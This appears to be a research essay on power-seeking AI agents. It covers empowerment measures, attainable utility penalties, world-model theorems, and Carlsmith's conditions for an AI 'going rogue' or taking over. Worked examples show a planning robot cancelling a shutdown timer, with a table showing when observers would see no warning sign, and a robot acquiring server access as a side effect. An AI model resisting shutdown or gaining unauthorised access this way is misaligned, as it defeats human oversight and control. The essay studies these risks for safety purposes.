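These results count against the claim in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) that learning an accurate causal model necessarily increases empowerment and that increasing empowerment leads to a more accurate model. The first part may hold for the control an agent can actually use, but it does not hold for the empowerment the agent computes from its model, because discovering the wall in front of the annex would lower the robot's estimate for the passage from 3.17 bits to 0. The evidence against the second part is the agent with the table, which sought empowerment and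 learned almost nothing. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) calls the theoretical relation between empowerment and methods for improving a model unclear. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an agent may settle in a small area if it can switch between many states there.

### Language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, use empowerment to evaluate agents built on language models. They measure effective empowerment, which depends on what the agent tends to do:

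$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_t}\left[I(a_t; s_* \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $s_*$ is a state that the agent reaches a random number of steps later under its own policy $\pi$. Effective empowerment doesn't take a maximum over action distributions, so a robot that always chose room B would have an effective empowerment of 0 in the hall, though it could have entered any of three rooms. A low score therefore doesn't show that an agent lacks power. The researchers gave their agents many different goals to get varied behaviour, but the measure doesn't use the goals.

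The estimator EELMA turns the text of observations and actions into vectors. It learns to score how well a later observation fits the present one, both with and without the action. The average difference between the two scores estimates how much the action affects later observations. Using vectors keeps EELMA from treating "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as separate states, which a simple count would do.

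The researchers tested EELMA on text versions of a 5 × 5 grid and of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where four disks on three rods allow 81 arrangements. In both, they could calculate the true effective empowerment, and its rank correlation with EELMA's estimates was between 0.80 and 0.94. An agent shut in by fixed boxes had the lowest score, and one that could push the boxes had the highest.

EELMA learns from what happened after the agent acted, so no planner searches for states where a model's estimates are too high. Its estimate still omits options the agent never used. Song and colleagues report that the estimates correlate strongly with task performance in web browsing and tool use. This supports empowerment as a sign of general competence, but task performance does not directly measure how many outcomes an agent controls. The researchers also suggest that actions with high estimates could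 help people monitor agents, because such actions often occur at pivotal moments.

### Penalising changes in power

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses an estimate of power as a restraint. The designer chooses $n$ auxiliary reward functions, which need not have anything to do with the task. For taking action $a$ in state $s$, the agent receives

$$r - \lambda\,\frac{d_1 + \dots + d_n}{n}, \qquad d_i = \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\text{wait})\big|$$

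Here $r$ is the task reward and "wait" means doing nothing. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the value the agent could obtain under auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and pursued that goal perfectly afterwards. The weight $\lambda$ scales the penalty. Because the penalty uses an absolute value, it applies when the agent gains abilities as well as when it loses them.

Early tests of AUP used worlds with a few dozen states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. It concluded that AUP needed further research before anyone could apply it to large, changing environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tested AUP in SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. Their agents earned reward for building or removing certain cells. The reward did not depend on the fragile green patterns,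 and the side-effect score measured how much the agent disturbed them.

They built the auxiliary reward from a learned encoding:

1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps and recorded what it saw.
2. An encoder learned to compress each observation into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward.
3. A network learned the auxiliary values $Q$ over the next million steps.
4. The agent trained on its task with the penalty for another 3.9 million steps, while $\lambda$ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

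The schedule was slightly different in the two harder tasks. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects with AUP | Task reward with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Build cells, few green patterns | 28% of the baseline | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |
| Build cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Build cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% of the baseline |

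These reductions are real, because the score compares the final green cells with those that would have been there without the agent. However, the agents were tested in the environments where they had trained, and side effects tended to increase with more training environments, though they stayed below the baseline. A simpler penalty on any change to the starting state prevented more side effects in two of the three tasks without random cells, but it reduced reward. In the fourth task, which had random cells, agents with this penalty usually earned no reward.

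It is less clear whether the penalty worked by measuring power. In SafeLife, one auxiliary reward worked well and more than two worked poorly, even though POWER averages over many goals and more rewards should therefore give a better estimate. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern lowers the value of most goals at once, so one goal can stand in for many. They also suggest that the penalty may have guided the agent towards its task, which would explain why reward sometimes rose.

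### When the penalty protects the wrong door

An AUP agent can preserve only the abilities that its auxiliary values measure. Suppose the hall has doors to rooms A, B and C, and a fourth door with a wall behind it. The robot can save time by taking a route that permanently jams one of the doors. Each auxiliary goal is worth 1 if the robot can still reach that goal's room and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is 1. The learned values merge rooms B and C and include a nonexistent room D behind the fourth door.

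| | Accurate values | Learned values |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary goals | A, B, C | A, "B or C", D |
| Penalty for jamming the door to C | 1/3 | 0 |
| Penalty for jamming the fourth door | 0 | 1/3 |

If each shortcut is worth 0.2, the robot with the learned values takes the one that shuts off room C but gives up the other to keep access to a door that leads nowhere. The learned values can also miss gains in power. A robot that acquired an online account its encoder does not represent would not be penalized for the extra power.

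The SafeLife agents were more at risk of missing real options than of counting false ones. They had no model that predicted transitions, and the auxiliary network learned from a million steps in the real game, so a false option could come only from an error in the network's value estimates. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary values don't reflect.

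### How far the small tasks carry

Estimated power followed real control most closely in the text games and in LPE's tasks, where researchers could compare the estimates with true values or with the states that the agents reached. On the pendulum, the estimates ranked the states in about the right order. All these systems have few underlying variables, and an agent can try most of what they allow within a reasonable training run, so a learned model is unlikely to omit an important option or include one that doesn't exist.

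An agent may need a long and exact sequence of actions to obtain money, passwords or access to other computers, and ordinary training data may never include that sequence. A high correlation on a 5 × 5 grid is weak evidence that an estimate of power would count such an option. A more relevant test would leave one room out of the training data, or record a blocked door as open, and then compare the estimate with what the agent can really reach. Researchers could run this test on the same small tasks, where they already know the right answer.

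## When power in the model becomes power in the environment

The robot may never reach a room, even if the room exists in both the building and the robot's model. To gain real power on purpose, a planner needs latent states that include the option and a search or learned value that takes it into account. It also needs accurate enough predictions along the route and the means to carry out the actions.

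### From a represented option to an executed plan

Even when the latent states include an option, the planner won't find it unless the search tries the actions that lead there. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot arm stacking three blocks. The planner used the simulator itself as its model, so its predictions were perfect, but a separate program chose which actions the planner considered. When that program made mistakes and the search budget was small, the planner failed badly.

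The option must also affect the plan's score. Suppose the robot sorts parcels during a day of 100 steps and earns 1 for each step it works. A timer will switch it off permanently after step 40. A lever behind a panel cancels the timer, but removing the panel takes $d$ steps, during which the robot earns nothing. A planner that looked ahead to the end of the day would remove any panel it could get off in time, because it would gain 60 more steps of work.

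Suppose the planner looks only 10 steps ahead and plans again after every step. Until step 30, it predicts that the robot will run for all 10 steps whether or not it removes the panel, so removing the panel looks like a pure loss. After $t$ steps, with $t$ between 30 and 40, continuing to work scores $40 - t$ and removing the panel scores $10 - d$. The table shows the choice at the last moment when the robot could still finish removing the panel in time.

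| Steps to remove the panel | Last chance to start | Score for working on | Score for removing the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | After step 37 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | After step 36 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | After step 35 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | After step 34 | 6 | 4 |

With a three-step panel, removal starts to score higher after step 34. Someone who watched the robot's first 33 steps would see no sign that it would resist shutdown. With a six-step panel, the robot keeps working until it is switched off. In general, a planner that looks $H$ steps ahead cancels the timer only if $d$ is less than $H/2$.

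A learned value at the end of the search can change this. Suppose removing the panel takes six steps, and the planner adds an estimate of the reward still to come after its 10 predicted steps. For a robot that keeps working, an accurate estimate is 90 if the timer has been cancelled and 30 otherwise. At the start of the day, removing the panel scores 4 + 90 = 94, while continuing to work scores 10 + 30 = 40. The robot can therefore plan from the start to avoid shutdown, even though none of its predicted steps includes shutdown. But if no robot cancelled the timer in training, the estimate might be 30 either way, and the robot would leave the panel alone.

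Learned value estimates can carry this kind of information. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied an agent that learned to play the game Crafter without an explicit model. They changed one feature of a game state at a time and recorded how the agent's estimate of future reward changed. After long training, the estimate reflected what each achievement requires, what raises or lowers health, and that the game's total reward is finite. An engineer who checked only a planner's predicted steps could miss consequences captured in its value estimate.

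An agent can tolerate less accurate predictions if it can recover from its mistakes. Suppose each step of a 40-step route goes as predicted 99% of the time. A robot that follows a fixed plan, and fails if any step goes wrong, completes the route with probability $0.99^{40}$, or about 67%. If it can see each failure and try the step again, it always completes the route eventually, in about 40.4 attempts on average. If two of the steps allow no second try, its chance of success is about 98%, however many other steps the route has.

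Finally, the agent must be able to carry out the plan. V-JEPA 2-AC often failed to grasp objects within its reach. Whatever its model predicts, a robot arm can't transfer money unless someone connects it to a payment system. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) discusses world models for computer use, coding and machine-learning engineering as well as robotics. Agents in those fields may be able to act directly on accounts and computing resources.

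### What replanning and retraining can repair

Replanning corrects the planner's information about where the robot is. If the robot slips and enters room B instead of room A, the next camera frame shows room B, and the new plan starts from there. But replanning doesn't change the model. If the robot could walk back out of the passage to the false annex, it would find the wall, return to the junction and plan again with a model that still showed nine rooms. Unless it remembered the wall, it would enter the passage again.

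Retraining on the failed attempt can correct the model. Once the model includes the wall, a far-sighted robot at the junction averages 5/6 instead of 0.63 in the original example. But one recording of the failure may not be enough if the model has learned from thousands of others in which similar passages had open doors.

In the original building, the robot can't leave the passage. Replanning from the dead end can't help because the robot has no alternatives to choose from there, and retraining the model can only help other robots. If 100 robots share the model and enter one at a time, a recording from the first to reach the wall can be used to correct the model for the rest. If all 100 start together with independently drawn goals, about 69 of them will be stuck before anyone can retrain the model.

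An irreversible step can also give a robot real power. If the lever permanently breaks the timer, retraining the model won't repair the timer.

Pursuing power that exists only in the model can still use up real resources or cause damage. A robot that expects nine rooms behind a wall might drain its battery drilling, and cut a cable on the way. It could also gain real power as a means to an end that doesn't exist. Suppose the passage has a locked door, and its key card also opens the building's server room. The robot takes the card to reach the nine rooms. It never finds them, but it now has access to the servers.

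### What competence reveals about a model

An agent that is good at long, varied tasks in the real world presumably knows a lot about how the world works, so one might infer that it has also modelled the real routes to power accurately. The best support for this inference is in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), which proves that an agent competent at enough goals must encode an accurate model of its environment.

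The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions, in which the agent observes the state and can get from any state to any other. Each basic goal requires a certain state or action now, at the next step or eventually. An analyst can combine these goals into a sequence, or ask the agent to complete any one of several sequences. The depth of the resulting goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

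The agent is a policy $\pi$ that chooses an action from the history so far and the goal $\psi$. It may have any architecture and any training, but it must choose deterministically. Its success rate must also be close enough to the best possible. For a maximum failure rate $\delta$, every goal up to depth $n$ must satisfy

$$P(\psi \mid \pi, s_0) \ge (1-\delta)\max_{\pi'}P(\psi \mid \pi', s_0)$$

Now let $p$ be the true probability that a given action leads from one given state to another. The policy determines an estimate $\hat p$ of it, with an error of at most

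$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}$$

The proof derives the estimate from the agent's choices. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of tries. The analyst asks the agent to try the door 100 times and have it open either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. The agent's first action commits it to one of these goals. If $k$ is 50, a competent agent chooses "more than 50", and if $k$ is 90, it chooses "at most 90". The value of $k$ at which its choice changes, divided by 100, estimates the probability that the door opens.

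The error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle deeper goals. The table shows the bound for an agent whose success rate is at most 10% below the best.

| True probability | Largest error at depth 101 | Depth that guarantees an error within 10% of the true probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | About 220 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | About 22,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.0047 | About 222,000 |

Raising the failure rate $\delta$ from 10% to 50% increases the largest error by only about a third. But rare outcomes are a problem, because at depth 101 the error for an outcome with probability 0.001 can be almost five times that probability.

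Even a fairly small error per transition can leave POWER uncertain. If an action has two equally likely results and the model's probabilities for them are off by 0.075 at every step, POWER can be off by up to 0.89 at $\gamma = 0.99$. To lower that limit to 0.09, the agent would have to be competent at goals with about 556,000 subgoals. These are worst cases, and the bound is zero for transitions that are certain to happen or certain not to.

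Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, so none of them met the theorem's condition. The recovered transition probabilities were still accurate on average, and their average error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

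A second theorem shows that no procedure can recover even partial information about the transition probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for immediate goals, meaning outcomes right after its first action.

### Average performance and hidden states

*General agents contain world models* requires competence at a whole class of goals. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only good average performance and allows the agent to randomise. The proofs of these "selection theorems" turn predictions into bets. The agent bets on whether an event will follow a given series of actions. If the event has probability $p$, let $m = |p - 1/2|$. An agent that makes the wrong bet with probability $w$ then loses this share of the best possible success rate:

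$$\delta = w\,\frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

Always betting against an event that is 90% likely wins 89% less often than always betting on it. An agent that wins on average only 1% less often than the best possible on such bets can therefore bet wrongly only about 1% of the time. If the events are 51% likely, it can bet wrongly about a quarter of the time with the same shortfall.

The same approach shows what an agent must remember when it can't see the whole state. Suppose two histories end with the same camera frame, but a payment has a 90% chance of going through after one and a 10% chance after the other. An agent whose memory merges the histories must bet the same way on the payment in both cases, so on average it scores 44% below the best possible. This extends the earlier argument about perfect predictors to agents that are good but imperfect.

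However, an agent can do well on average and still fail completely on a rare task. If one bet in 1,000 concerns a particular route to power, an agent that always gets that bet wrong may lose less than 0.1% overall. Nayebi acknowledges that no theorem can show that an agent must draw distinctions "never tested by the goals".

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original theorem to agents that randomise and see only part of the state, provided that the permitted failure rate $\delta$ is below 1/2. An agent allowed to fail more often could toss a coin between the analyst's two alternatives and reveal nothing. For deterministic agents that observe the full state, goals with only two alternatives are enough, and the error shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$.

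The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states, and an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer to observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying environment. The result might also fail if achieving a goal slowly counted for less, because the proof uses a policy that wanders at random until it reaches the right state.

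### Whether long tasks teach the routes to power

Success at long tasks is weaker evidence than these theorems require. In the proof by Richens and colleagues, the tasks are long because the agent repeats one transition many times and bets on how often each outcome occurs. An agent could do office work for a month, in thousands of steps, without testing whether a certain account can approve transfers, so we could infer little from the length of its work about how well it models that transition.

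*World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves a related limit. If an agent isn't competent at every goal it could reach, one can construct a false model under which the same behaviour still looks competent. The paper identifies two common sources of difficulty, rare transitions and bottleneck states, which an agent must pass through to reach many other states. A hall that leads to several rooms is a bottleneck. A password prompt can be one too, and an agent may have seen what lies beyond the prompt only if it once had the password.

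The theorems leave several kinds of transition unconstrained or only loosely constrained.

| Transition | Why a competent agent may mispredict it |
|---|---|
| A password guess that works once in 1,000 tries | The permitted error can exceed the true probability |
| A transfer from an account that no task uses | The agent loses nothing by being wrong |
| Permanent shutdown | The theorems for fully observed environments assume that the agent can always return |
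| A change that the agent's sensors don't register | Goals stated in terms of observations may not depend on it |
| An action that the agent can't perform reliably | The theorem in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* covers only actions likely to have their intended effect |

Permanent changes are the most serious omission, because avoiding shutdown is a standard example of power-seeking. The robot's building violates the assumption that no change is permanent, since the robot can't leave the dock once it enters. Nayebi's results for partly hidden environments don't state this assumption, but they would constrain predictions about shutdown only if the bets included shutdown.

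The theorems also don't establish that an agent uses its model to plan. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the policy encodes a model. They consider an agent that performs well by the standards of its own model, which may be false, and show that the same questions recover that model. An analyst could calculate POWER from it and compare the result with POWER in the environment, but would have to test the environment separately, because the agent's answers don't show whether its model is true.

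The inference is therefore reasonable for common, reversible steps that an agent's tasks already require, such as logging in or making a payment. Those steps may be enough to gain some real power. The inference is much weaker for an unfamiliar plan that must work on the first try.

### How long errors hold back large plans

Prediction errors may protect people from a robot's ambitious plans, but this protection can disappear quickly as the robot's model improves. Suppose a plan has 20 steps that the robot can't retry. The plan succeeds about 12% of the time if the model is right about each step with probability 0.9, and about 82% of the time if that probability is 0.99. If the robot can repeat the steps, the protection is weak even when the model is less accurate.

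Better models also stop planners from wasting effort on false options. Removing the false annex from the far-sighted robot's model raises the share of draws in which it enters the hall from 3/13 to 3/5, so the correction makes the robot more likely to seek the real power there. (It also goes to the dock more often.)

Removing irrelevant actions makes the remaining options easier to find. Khetarpal and colleagues consider a task that only one sequence of $L$ actions can solve. If a planner tries sequences at random with $n$ actions available at every step, it needs $n^L$ tries on average. If its model keeps only $k$ actions, including all the necessary ones, it needs $k^L$. With a five-step solution, cutting 100 actions to 10 reduces the average from 10 billion tries to 100,000. If the model omits a necessary action, the planner never succeeds.

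They tested a similar idea with language models on a simulated task in which a robot moves blocks close together. With three blocks, a planner that considered every action found no reward within its limit of four simulations. When a language model first suggested which actions were possible, the planner needed 2.75 simulations on average. Both planners used a language model to predict what each action would do, so narrowing the choice of actions was enough to make a real solution easier to find.

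Experience probably corrects false routes in an agent's world model more readily than it fills in missing ones. An agent that tries a false route collects evidence against it, but it has no reason to try a real route that its model omits. Omissions may therefore restrain an agent for longer. They are still a poor safeguard, because the agent can discover a missing route by accident or learn about it from new data, and designers have commercial reasons to make models more complete. More accurate models also have a longer safe horizon, so designers can let agents plan further ahead.

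### Having a route and taking it

An agent with an accurate model and a workable route to power may still have no reason to take that route. In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes what else must be true before an AI system "goes rogue", meaning that it seeks power in problematic and unintended ways.

Some of Carlsmith's prerequisites concern agency. The system must choose among plans and follow its chosen plan coherently enough to finish it. Its search must also include a rogue plan, which requires a world model good enough for the system to recognise a path to power and its benefits. (Wang's argument about non-human world models is relevant to which paths a system would recognise.) Other prerequisites concern motivation. The system must care about some outcome in the world over a period long enough to gain power and use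 it. Carlsmith gives the example of a system with ten minutes to finish a coding task, which might find extra computing power useful but have no time to hack into it.

The rogue plan must also look better to the system than the best alternative. Carlsmith separately considers how much the system values the power, how much it dislikes the steps needed to get it, how bad failure would be, and how satisfied it is with behaving as intended. Suppose success is worth 10 after accounting for the system's dislike of those steps, failure is worth −10, and behaving as intended is worth 2. Going rogue then has a higher expected value only if the chance of success is above 60%.

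The system decides whether to seek power based on the chance of success in its model, but how often it succeeds depends on the true chance in the environment. If the model predicts 90% and the true chance is 50%, the system makes the attempt and fails half the time. If the model predicts 50% and the true chance is 90%, the system passes up an attempt that would probably have worked.

This affects what Carlsmith calls option control, which means shaping a system's options rather than its motivations. The wall in front of the annex removes an option, but it doesn't deter a robot whose model leaves out the wall. Security measures can likewise block an attempt that a system doesn't expect them to block, but they can't discourage the system from trying. A system's aversion to failure restrains it only if its model predicts that it might fail.

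Carlsmith thinks that existing AI agents already meet many of the prerequisites for going rogue that concern agency and motivation. He is less sure that the incentives will favour going rogue, even for superintelligent systems. The argument that they will is simplest for a system that could take over the world easily and in many ways. It would run little risk of failure and could choose a method it didn't mind using, so even a modest benefit from power might be enough to motivate a takeover. For a system without that advantage, the details of its options and motivations matter much more.

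### Evidence from trained planners

A limited search of preprints found no experiment that measured a trained planner's power in both the model and the environment, and none in which such a planner acquired money, computing resources or unauthorised access. The Latent-GCE and LPE studies compared estimated empowerment with calculated or observed control, but their agents' objective was to increase empowerment itself.

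The block-moving experiments come close in one respect, because Khetarpal and colleagues measured reward both in the states the model generated and in the test environment.

| Blocks | Actions considered | Reward in imagined states | Reward in the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | All | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| 5 | Those suggested as possible | 0.92 | 1.56 |
| 7 | All | −0.19 | −0.84 |
| 7 | Those suggested as possible | 0.39 | 0.21 |

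The planners did better in the test environment than in the imagined states with five blocks, but worse with seven. Each figure is an average of only four runs, and the imagined rewards varied widely between runs, so most of the gaps could be due to chance. Reward on one task also doesn't measure how many other goals the robot could have achieved.

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) notes that the model-based agents DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 have achieved complex behaviour in domains ranging from locomotion to Minecraft. Gathering materials is an ordinary part of playing Minecraft, so success there doesn't show that an agent seeks resources to have more options.

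The unauthorised access by AI systems that came to light in 2026 involved language-model agents. No one has shown that those agents planned over a separate learned world model.
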